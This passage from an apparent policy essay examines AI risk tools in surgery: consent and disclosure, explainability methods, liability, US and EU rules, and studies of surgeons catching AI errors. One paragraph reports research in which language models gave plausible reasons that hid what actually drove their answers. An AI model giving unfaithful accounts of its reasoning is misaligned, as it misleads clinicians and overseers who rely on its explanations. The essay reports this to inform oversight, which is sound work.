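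The sceptics have a stronger argument when they object that a notice without content informs nobody. The court in *Montgomery* supports them, warning that doctors do not fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature. A line on a consent form about the hospital's use of AI would have told the aneurysm patient nothing about her chances. The surgeon may not be able to add much either. According to *Ethical Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Surgery* (2026), numerous studies have found that patients and clinicians often understand AI tools too poorly for truly informed consent.

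Letting patients opt out creates other problems. A physician in Houston pointed out that users cannot switch some models off, and asked whether a patient who objects would then have to go elsewhere for care. Some participants suggested telling patients about AI without offering an opt-out. Refusing the software would have given the aneurysm patient little protection, because the surgeon would have used a printed table or personal judgment instead, and either might have underestimated the danger to a frail patient just as badly. A second estimate from a frailty specialist would have helped her more.

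### What patients want and what the law requires

Direct evidence of patients' wishes is limited, and most of it comes from outside surgery. The patients in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* disagreed about whether they needed to be told. One said of the physician, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me", and compared AI to a plumber's tools. Another wanted to know, because the doctor's opinion would then be partly the AI's. Those who trusted their physician tended to want less detail, and those with a stronger need for control wanted more. A patient who lets a doctor choose the tools presumably assumes that the doctor has checked them, which the aneurysm surgeon had not done.

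Doctors seem to favour disclosure in principle. Alhazmi (2025), in *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, surveyed 201 physicians of all kinds in Saudi Arabia. Of these, 85.1% agreed that patients must always know when AI is involved in their diagnosis or treatment, and 82.1% wanted the consent form to mention any recommendation from AI. But only 25.9% had used AI in the previous year, while 91.5% said they always discussed alternatives with patients before obtaining consent to use it. Many were probably describing what they think a doctor should do.

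Even less is known about whom patients hold responsible. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged imaginary cases where a patient came to harm. Doctors who rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care were no safer from liability than those who followed it. This suggests that people expect the doctor to answer for the decision either way, but it doesn't show how they would divide responsibility among the doctor, the hospital and the developer. In Ireland, most of the consultants, trainees and students whom Braunstein and colleagues surveyed wanted several parties to share primary responsibility for complications, but patients may see this differently.

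Some legislatures have made disclosure compulsory without waiting for better evidence. Their laws apply in different circumstances:

- **European Union.** Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required disclosure when a person interacts directly with an AI system. This covers a chatbot that answers a patient's questions before surgery. It would not cover the aneurysm tool if only the surgeon used it.
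- **Italy.** Article 7 of Law 132/2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, so an Italian surgeon would have to mention the aneurysm tool.
- **Texas.** Senate Bill 1188 requires health care workers to disclose any use of AI for diagnosis and to review AI-generated records closely. It may not reach the aneurysm tool, which estimated the risk of surgery after doctors had already made the diagnosis.

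A surgeon could satisfy a bare duty to mention AI in one sentence and leave the patient believing that her risk was 3%.

### What to tell the aneurysm patient

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician first says that an AI system will assist and that a human remains responsible. A plain-language label then explains what the tool is for, its main limits, and any groups for whom it may perform differently. The patient repeats the main points in their own words, can read a longer explanation, and may ask for a decision without AI. The proposal concerns diagnosis, but the format would also suit a risk score. Its example of a group that needs a caution is patients over 75, which would include the 78-year-old aneurysm patient.

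In the basic case, a surgeon who had asked about frailty might tell her:

> "A computer program estimates the risk of dying from this operation at about 3 in 100. I can't find evidence that it has been tested on people as frail as you, and I think your risk is higher. If we watch the aneurysm instead, there is about a 6 in 100 chance that it will kill you. So the operation is safer only if your risk of dying from it is below 6 in 100."

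The last sentence is the most useful because she learns from it whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low, and how large an error would matter. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would include neither. She can then ask for an assessment of her frailty before deciding. The explanation also leaves room for her own priorities. Cobianchi and colleagues mention a chef with tongue cancer, for whom losing the sense of taste might outweigh the benefit of the clinically best operation. The aneurysm patient might likewise care more about the next two years at home than about her total risk of death.

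What the surgeon could add depends on who knew about the weakness. In the hospital variant, the hospital should have given its surgeons the numbers, for example that six of its last 50 frail patients died, although the tool had predicted one or two deaths. In the surgeon variant, the surgeon would have had to read the printed warning to prepare the disclosure, and might then have reconsidered the operation before speaking to the patient. The developer variant is the hardest to fix, because a company that hides a weakness will also leave it off the label. If the label had to state how many frail patients were in the tests and how many of them died, such an omission would be easier to notice.

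In an emergency, the surgeon would need to explain less beforehand. If the aneurysm had already ruptured, the patient would almost certainly die without repair, so the difference between 3% and 12% would rarely change the decision. The surgeon could mention the software briefly to her or her family and explain the rest afterwards.

In either situation, the surgeon should write down what the tool estimated, what the patient was told about it, and why the surgeon did or didn't rely on it. Kinross and colleagues want clinical records to state the role and extent of AI in each decision. If the patient died, an investigator could then tell from the record whether she had agreed to a 3% risk or to an uncertain one.

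## Whether a surgical AI tool must explain itself

For the aneurysm patient, the surgeon could honestly have written that they relied on the tool's 3% estimate because nothing made them doubt it. Doctors, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether that reason is enough when nobody can follow how the software reached its figure.

### What could justify relying on it

The strictest view is that the surgeon needs the tool's reasons. Lopes and colleagues hold that explainable AI in surgery "must be a prerequisite for responsible innovation". Surgeons have to appraise advice critically, which they can't do if they see only an output. A consultant would not act on a trainee's recommendation to operate if the trainee could not explain it. Reasons also let the surgeon account for what the tool left out. If the surgeon knows that the 3% estimate was based on the patient's age and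 kidney function, they can ask how her frailty would change it. But Lopes and colleagues also accept that rigorous testing and monitoring can make a high-stakes tool trustworthy even if its explanations are coarse. This is a large concession, because it makes explanation only one of several ways to justify relying on a tool.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should use models they can read, such as a short list of rules or a table of points, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin points out that an explanation of an opaque model usually comes from a second, simpler calculation that imitates it. The imitation can't match the model for every patient, or the model would be unnecessary. If it matches for 90% of patients, it misdescribes the model for the other 10%, and the user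 can't tell which patients those are.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, arguing that they often do just as well when the data consist of meaningful entries, such as age or a blood result. In one of Rudin's examples, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues (2025) offer some support from surgery in *Ethical Pitfalls in AI-Based Predictive Models in Surgery*. They cite a comparison of six modelling techniques in which logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each factor, slightly outperformed random forests, which combine many decision trees. They suggest that developers build several kinds of model on the same data and compare them, which seems sensible because one comparison cannot show which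 kind will perform best elsewhere. Rudin's claim is harder to apply to scans and video, because a single pixel has no medical meaning.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, but this was because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor could see this rule in a readable model and remove it. Surgical records may mislead models in a similar way. Surgeons tend to operate only on the fittest of their frail patients, so a model could underestimate how much frailty matters.

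The philosopher Alex John London argues that a tool need not explain itself if it works. His *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) compares opaque models to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. London worries that patients will suffer if doctors choose a less accurate model because they can understand it. Surgeons have also acted on persuasive explanations that were wrong. In the 1950s they tied off arteries in the chest to treat angina, on the theory that this would send more blood to the heart. Two small trials then found that cutting the skin alone relieved the pain about as well.

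Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that people may trust an output if it comes from a process that is usually right. They look for evidence of this in checks of the software against its specification and against reality, tests of how well it handles altered inputs, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that even when an output is reliable, the doctor must still decide what to do for the patient, which is a moral question.

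The comparison with drugs is stronger than it first appears, but it holds only if the tool is reliable for patients like the one being treated. Aspirin is dangerous for children with influenza or chickenpox because it can trigger Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the brain and liver. Doctors discovered this by comparing groups of patients, without first understanding the mechanism, and the packet now carries a warning. The aneurysm surgeon had no comparable evidence about how reliable the tool was for patients like the one being treated.

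It also matters who gets to check a tool, because a developer may sincerely believe it is reliable and still be wrong. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The developer had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76–83% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. In Michigan the figure was 63%. Although the study was not about surgery, surgical risk scores learn from similar records and can fail in the same way in a new hospital.

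For this reason, some people care less about explanations than about published test results and a good record of each case. *Auditable medical AI in surgery* (Mastari, 2026) focuses on the record, which should let investigators establish after an injury what the system's output was based on, which source it used and when. Software that answers surgeons' questions in text would draw only on an approved collection of dated documents. If these did not support an answer, the software would give no answer and record why. Each log entry would contain a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry would break every later link, and an outsider with a trusted starting point could detect this. For live overlays, where the software processes many frames a second, it would save important events in batches so that logging did not slow the display.

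Mastari, who founded a company that developed specifications for this design, offers no clinical results. The chain of codes would prove only that nobody had tampered with the aneurysm patient's 3% figure, which would still be wrong.

### How software produces an explanation

The usual explanation for a risk score is a list of features with a number beside each. SHAP, a popular method for calculating these numbers, uses a formula from game theory that was designed to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. It starts from the model's average prediction, adds the patient's features one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the prediction. Because these changes depend on the order in which features are added, SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

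Suppose the aneurysm tool uses only age and kidney function, and its average prediction is 3%. (These figures are invented.) When the method reveals only that the patient is 78, the prediction rises to 3.8%. When it reveals only that her kidneys are healthy, the prediction falls to 2.4%. With both facts it is 3%. Age therefore adds 0.8 points if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, an average of 0.7. Healthy kidneys subtract 0.6 or 0.8, also an average of 0.7. The surgeon would see this:

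| Feature | Effect on predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| Average patient | 3.0% |
| Age 78 | +0.7 points |
| Healthy kidneys | −0.7 points |
| This patient | 3.0% |

Every line of the table correctly describes the model and agrees with what surgeons believe about age and kidneys, but the estimate is still too low by a factor of four. The method divides the prediction among the factors the model used, so it cannot reveal a risk the model left out. An alert surgeon might notice that frailty is missing. If the tool did include frailty but had learned too little about it, the table might show "frailty, +0.3 points", which would be worse because the software would appear to have accounted for frailty.

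LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The alterations are random, so two runs can give different explanations for the same patient. Lopes and colleagues therefore advise caution with LIME in surgery.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map. Many image models pass a scan through layers of filters, the last of which produces a set of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the scan. A method called Grad-CAM calculates how much the model's score for its answer would change if each pattern were stronger. It weights each grid by that amount, adds the grids together, drops the negative values and stretches the result over the scan as colours. The grid is often only seven cells by seven, so the smooth colours make the map look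 more precise than it is.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how the model used them. If planning software mismeasured the length of healthy artery above an aneurysm, the map could still highlight exactly the right stretch. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky for which the maps supporting "husky" and "flute" look almost the same. A surgeon normally sees only the map for the model's answer, and naturally reads it as support for that answer.

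Some heat maps barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced what trained models had learned with random numbers and drew the maps again. The Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, a variant with crisper outlines, stayed much the same because they mostly traced edges in the picture. This gives good reason to doubt that Guided Grad-CAM is more reliable, although its maps do look clearer and Lopes and colleagues list it among the techniques that improve both the clarity and reliability of heat maps. Lopes and colleagues also note that most explanation methods suit one kind of input, whereas operating-theatre software may combine video, scans and sensor readings.

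Language models can explain their answers fluently, but the reasons they give may not be the real ones. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then leaned towards "A" on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern in the examples. Models have improved greatly since, but a multidisciplinary team still can't assume that the reasons given under an AI summary are the ones that produced it.

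### Whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice

The best-known experiment comes from hospital medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps with the advice. The biased models' heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave these clinicians a visible clue to the bias.

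| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Good model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Good model, heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 points |

Biased advice lowered accuracy by eleven points, and the heat maps recovered only about two of them, a difference small enough to be chance. Most clinicians followed the biased advice about as readily when a heat map hinted at the bias as when they had no heat map. The participants were not surgeons, and their answers did not affect anyone's treatment. But they could at least compare the heat map with an X-ray, a check that a risk score does not allow.

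An experiment on predicting blood needs for surgery suggests that explanations can make an AI's advice more persuasive. Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, asked 63 surgeons and physicians how much blood patients would need for an operation, before and after they saw an AI's recommendation. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI's recommendation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 with the chart and an explanation in clinical language. Greater acceptance helps if the advice is good, but the experiment did not measure whether participants could tell good advice from bad, so it does not show that they would have resisted a wrong recommendation with an equally polished explanation.

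In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of AI explanation among 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One marked the suspicious area on the image, and the other showed similar images from earlier cases. When the AI was right, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with similar cases. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, so the type of explanation made almost no difference.

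The result was more encouraging in dermatology, where Chanda and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose skin lesions with help from AI. Their accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that named the features dermatologists look for, such as an irregular network of pigment, than with an AI that gave no reasons. Explanations probably work best when, as in this study, they use clinicians' own concepts and name features that clinicians can check. An overlay that outlines an artery can meet these conditions because the surgeon can look for the artery. A risk score meets them only in part, because the surgeon can check that the patient is 78 but not that being 78 adds 0.7 points.

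None of these experiments tested surgeons on a real decision to operate. Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for explainable AI is stronger in radiology, pathology and ophthalmology than in trauma, emergency surgery or complex cancer surgery, where records are messier and there are fewer good studies. The results so far are a poor basis for relying on explanations as the main protection against a wrong estimate.

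### The "Oracle" and the "AI Colleague"

Explanations can also affect who pays. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary diagnostic systems, an "Oracle" that gives an answer without reasons and an "AI Colleague" that justifies its answers as well as a doctor could. Their argument uses assumed costs and no data on real doctors or lawsuits.

Take the Oracle first. Let *p* be the chance that it is right, and *L* the cost to a doctor of full liability for a mistake. A doctor who disagrees with the Oracle is liable whenever it was right, which costs *pL* on average. A doctor who agrees is liable only when it was wrong, and can then argue that a careful person would also have trusted it or that the product was defective. If the doctor ends up with a share *s* of the liability, agreeing costs (1 − *p*)*sL*. Agreeing is therefore cheaper whenever

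*p* > *s* / (1 + *s*).

Agreeing with the Oracle is in the doctor's interest once the Oracle is right more than a third of the time if the doctor bears half the liability, or more than half the time if the doctor bears all of it. Any system good enough to sell would be right that often, so self-interested doctors would always agree with it, even when their own judgment was better. Wei and colleagues call this a new frontier of defensive medicine, meaning care that protects the doctor more than the patient.

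The AI Colleague removes the excuse. Because doctors can examine its reasoning, they are fully liable both for accepting a bad answer and for rejecting a good one. They now choose between agreeing every time and checking each answer. Wei and colleagues assume that a doctor's chance of catching an error is *k* × *p* × *E*, where *k* is the doctor's diligence and *E* the quality of the explanation, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Less diligent doctors also reject more correct answers. Checking is the cheaper policy if the doctor's diligence exceeds

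*k′* = (1 − *pE*) / [(1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*].

The threshold is 0.5 when the explanation is perfect, so even a fairly careless doctor does better by checking. Wei and colleagues conclude that explainability keeps the doctor in charge, and that regulators should consider both explainability and accuracy when they certify diagnostic software.

The formula's result is less reassuring when explanations are mediocre. For a system that is right 70% of the time with an explanation of quality 0.5, the threshold is 0.81. If accuracy rises to 95%, the threshold rises to about 0.95, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reject by mistake. All but the most diligent doctors would then save themselves effort by agreeing every time, as they did with the Oracle, but without the same justification.

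Jabbour's experiment casts doubt on the assumption that better explanations help doctors catch errors. If courts accept that assumption and it is false, doctors become liable for mistakes they are no better at detecting. Companies could then shift blame to doctors, as in Elish's crumple zone, by adding explanations to their products. Wei and colleagues write that once a product is accurate enough to certify, explainability matters more to the manufacturer than accuracy does, because only explainability moves control and responsibility to the practitioner.

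They would make the manufacturer solely liable if an explanation misrepresented how the system reached its answer. This exception would not help the aneurysm surgeon, because the table showing age and kidney function described the model accurately. The company could argue in court that the surgeon had seen the basis for the estimate and should have noticed that frailty was missing. That criticism is reasonable in the basic case, but it would be outrageous in the developer variant, where the company would be using a list of two features to shift the blame for a weakness it had concealed. Courts would do better to ask whether the information could have helped a reasonable surgeon notice the error than whether the product included an explanation.

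### What American rules require

US law gives developers a reason to let clinicians check the basis of a recommendation. Under a 2016 statute, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works with ordinary medical information about the patient, or with sources such as guidelines and studies.
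3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis of the recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the fourth condition. The developer should name the intended patients and the required data, and describe in plain language how it built and tested the software. The description should let clinicians judge whether the data represent their own patients, and should cover groups in whom the software is untested or performs unevenly. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. The FDA does not include heat maps or SHAP charts in these recommendations. It thinks it helps if clinicians can see how the logic applied to their patient, but it mostly asks for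 evidence about testing.

In its revised guidance on clinical decision support software, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant, if the software uses accepted clinical facts and a professional reviews the result. Software that predicts death during an operation from near real-time measurements is still a device. Software that measures scans is also still a device, which would include planning software for stent-grafts. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition for exemption because the clinician has too little time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't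 explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The aneurysm tool resembles the transplant example because it used recorded facts and the operation was planned. If its developer had followed the guidance, the surgeon would have found a statement about frail patients in the documentation. But the guidance is not binding, and software that meets the conditions needs no FDA clearance, so the agency would not routinely check for that statement. An opaque tool fails the fourth condition and therefore counts as a device, but its maker can still sell it by satisfying the rules for devices.

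A separate American rule concerns software inside electronic health records. Developers of certified record systems had until the end of 2024 to supply information about the decision support they include, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The information covers the intended use, out-of-scope uses, and the training and testing data, in plain language that the user can reach from the screen. In a February 2026 letter, the California Attorney General's Office compared these "model cards" to a nutrition label. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applies only to tools included in certified record software. It therefore does not cover a calculator that the surgeon opens on a separate web page.

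The label may soon disappear, because the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), which runs the certification programme, wants to "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. This was still a proposal in August 2026. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The agency may well be right that few doctors open the label during a consultation, but hospitals choosing a tool and investigators examining a death have more time and a stronger reason to read it. A test of clinical usefulness at the bedside would not measure its value to them.

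### What the EU AI Act will require, and when

The EU's AI Act will give European surgeons stronger rules, but these do not apply yet. The Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that this covers the vast majority of such devices, including decision support tools. The aneurysm tool would probably escape device regulation in the United States but would probably be a high-risk device in Europe.

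Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. They must include information that helps explain an output only where applicable, so the Act does not ban opaque models. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias and being able to disregard or override the output. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs for at least six months. That is short for surgery, because a family may take longer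 to ask for an investigation.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on AI, but it applies to a different list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and emergency triage. A patient whose surgeon used an ordinary risk tool would not normally have this right.

The dates changed in the summer of 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties:

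| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices, a year later than first planned |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already on the market |

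A device that a company starts selling before August 2028 is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, this exemption covers the whole model, so the company could keep selling copies. The exception for public authorities may matter a great deal if it includes public hospitals. If it doesn't, the old version of a surgical tool could stay in use for years without the documentation that its competitors must supply.

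The duties for medical devices could also shrink before they take effect. Device manufacturers had lobbied for device law alone to govern their products. The Omnibus did not make this change, but a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, expects that few provisions of the AI Act would then still apply to medical devices. Supporters of the change argue that manufacturers would otherwise have to satisfy two sets of rules for the same product. Whether patients lose anything depends on whether device law gains equivalent duties on instructions, oversight and logs.

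### What would have exposed the 3% error

Suppose the aneurysm tool's developer had published only its overall results. On the invented figures, a thousand patients would have produced the following:

| Patients | Number | Deaths predicted | Deaths that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 100 | 3 | 12 |
| Not frail | 900 | 27 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |

The bottom row shows no error, so a surgeon who relied on it would have had published evidence that the model was reliable and would still have operated. Only the first row shows the error, and it also shows the error's size, which no explanation of the model could. A chart of the model's features might have prompted the surgeon to raise the estimate, but not shown whether to raise it above 6%, the risk of watching instead of operating.

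The number of frail patients in the test also matters. Six deaths among 50 would be compatible with a true risk of about 5% to 24%, which is enough to reject the tool's 3% but not to establish whether the risk exceeds 6%. With 24 deaths among 200, the range would narrow to about 8% to 17%, and the surgeon would know that repair was the more dangerous option for the average frail patient.

A warning for unusual patients would be less dependable. Ben Hmido and colleagues suggest that software should alert the surgeon when a patient's profile lies outside the standard deviation of the data used to develop it. Applied literally to a tool that used five independent, normally distributed measurements, this rule would flag about 85% of patients, because they would fall outside the range on at least one. Designers can loosen the rule, but the alert would still depend only on what the tool records.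 If frailty was not an input, the software would not have distinguished this patient from an ordinary woman of 78 with healthy kidneys.

The same gap would limit the case record. Even a large collection of records, matched with outcomes, would reveal the error only if the hospital could add a measure of frailty from elsewhere in the patients' notes, which it can't do if staff never assess frailty. The easiest useful step might therefore be a short frailty assessment for every older patient before surgery, whether or not the tool uses the result.

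In the basic case, nobody had results for frail patients to publish, so a duty to disclose has to include saying which groups nobody has tested, as the FDA recommends. In the developer variant, only a regulator or court with access to the company's files could be confident of finding the results.

In the surgeon variant, the surgeon ignored a warning that was already in print, so publishing more information would not have helped. Putting the warning beside the risk estimate might have, because a surgeon is less likely to overlook it there than in a manual. The display could read, "3%. This tool underestimates risk in frail patients."

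## Whether surgeons catch the tool's errors

A warning beside the tool's estimate helps only if the surgeon acts on it. Much of the argument about responsibility assumes that surgeons can tell good advice from bad. If they can, it is fairer to hold them answerable for following a wrong estimate, and their review makes the software safer. A test of this assumption has to measure both how often surgeons follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice, because a surgeon who rejected half of all suggestions at random would stop half of the errors but also discard half of the good advice.

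### An experiment with mock overlays

STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an article in a newsletter for surgeons, summarises a study by Morais and colleagues in *Surgical Endoscopy* that tested whether surgeons catch an AI tool's errors. Nineteen surgeons judged mock AI overlays on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. The overlays suggested where to cut, and the surgeons accepted 76.9% of the correct ones and 60.6% of the wrong ones (43 of 71).

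The surgeons could therefore tell correct overlays from incorrect ones, but not well. Their decisions were right 65.4% of the time. By these percentages, about 160 of the overlays they judged were correct, so they would have been right about 69% of the time if they had accepted every overlay without looking.

Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases and surgeons accept its suggestions at the same rates:

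| Tool's suggestions | Surgeon accepts | Surgeon rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 correct | 69 | 21 |
| 10 wrong | 6 | 4 |

Surgeons reject about four of the ten wrong suggestions, but they also reject 21 correct ones. Of the 75 suggestions they follow, 8% are wrong, compared with 10% if they had followed all 100.

Whether this review is worthwhile depends on what the surgeon does after rejecting a suggestion. Rejecting a good line does no harm if the surgeon then cuts along another safe one. If rejecting it carries some risk, review is worthwhile only when following a wrong suggestion is more than about five times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. That is plausible in gallbladder surgery, where a misplaced cut can injure the main bile duct. But review becomes less worthwhile as tools improve. If a tool were right in 99 of 100 cases, the same rates would mean that surgeons rejected nearly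 60 correct suggestions for every error they stopped.

The real rates in an operating theatre could be better or worse. A surgeon looking at a still image cannot move the camera, pull on the tissue or ask a colleague, any of which might expose a bad line. But about three in ten of the mock overlays were wrong, and surgeons may watch a tool that errs so often more closely than one that rarely does. The experiment included only 71 wrong overlays, so the true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from about 49% to 71%, and the uncertainty is greater still because each surgeon judged several images. The experiment also did not measure any harm from rejecting a correct suggestion, so nobody knows whether the fivefold condition holds.

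### How much of this is automation bias

A surgeon who accepts a wrong overlay might have chosen the same bad line without it, so the error is not necessarily due to automation bias. To isolate that bias, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the AI's answer.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. Wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%, and earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. These figures are far below 60.6% partly because they leave out everyone who was wrong from the start. The rate may also differ for surgeons, because pathologists can study an image at length.

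AI can cause this kind of error and still reduce errors overall. Leivaditis and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 cases of possible injury to a knee ligament. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it, but 45.5% of the remaining errors came from automation bias, or trusting the AI too much. In 100 diagnoses, that is about 13 errors without AI and fewer than four with it, one or two of them due to automation bias. A patient would be right to prefer a clinician who uses the AI, even though that clinician could still misdiagnose them.

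None of these rates includes what Rosbach and colleagues call omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, if an AI summary leaves out a patient's two falls, it gives the multidisciplinary team no incorrect statement to catch.

### Overlays that helped

Surgeons have done better with real overlays. In Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, 20 surgeons watched clips from four stomach cancer operations and drew the line along which they would cut. They then watched the same clips with the pancreas and nearby blood vessels coloured in by AI, and drew the line again. Three experts rated the lines without knowing which condition they came from. The odds of an unsafe line were a quarter as high with the overlay. (If half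 the lines had been unsafe without it, one in five would have been unsafe with it.)

Participants always saw the overlay on their second look at each case, so some of this improvement may have come from seeing the case again. Most were also inexperienced, having led a median of three such operations. They improved even though the software traced the vessels poorly, scoring 0.28 for one major artery on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with an expert's outline. This overlay showed anatomy and left the surgeon to choose where to cut, whereas the mock overlays in the gallbladder experiment proposed the cut. Surgeons may find it easier to work around an inaccurate outline than to reject a proposed cut, but no experiment here compared the two designs.

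Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, tested Eureka, the overlay that colours tissues during bowel surgery. They randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch videos of real operations with or without it. Two videos showed an injury to a ureter, the tube that carries urine from a kidney to the bladder. Of the surgeons without the overlay, 22.7% and 28.0% recognised these injuries, compared with 40.0% and 50.7% of those with it. The overlay made no significant difference for an injury to the pancreas, and it did not lead surgeons to report more injuries in videos that had none. (One of the study's authors is affiliated with Anaut, Eureka's maker.)

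This is good evidence that an overlay can help surgeons notice a surgeon's mistake. It is weaker evidence about whether they would notice the software's mistakes, but it gives some reason to doubt it. The participants knew that some videos contained an injury, and the software had coloured the ureter for them. Even so, about half or more missed the damage, and only one in five identified it as it happened. A surgeon who is busy operating would have to notice a wrong overlay under harder conditions than the participants faced.

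### Surgeon, tool and both together on operative risk

*Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery* (El Moheb, Gebran and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the aneurysm surgeon's task, which was to judge a number. The researchers wrote up the cases of 150 real emergency patients as they had first appeared and asked 30 surgeons to predict what happened within 30 days of surgery. Half the surgeons worked alone, and half used POTTER, an AI risk calculator. As in the sepsis study, the scores below measure how well predictions rank patients by risk, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

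| Outcome | Surgeons alone | POTTER alone | Surgeons using POTTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.841 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| Dependence on a ventilator | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.834 |
| Bleeding that needed a transfusion | 0.735 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Pneumonia | 0.753 | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| Septic shock | 0.820 | 0.816 | 0.712 |

POTTER improved surgeons' predictions of death, bleeding and pneumonia, but surgeons using it never outperformed POTTER alone. They gained almost nothing from its much better predictions about ventilators, and for septic shock they did worse than either POTTER alone or surgeons without it. Each group had 15 surgeons, so chance may explain part of the septic shock result. Still, these results give little support to the idea that surgeons keep the tool's good predictions and correct its bad ones.

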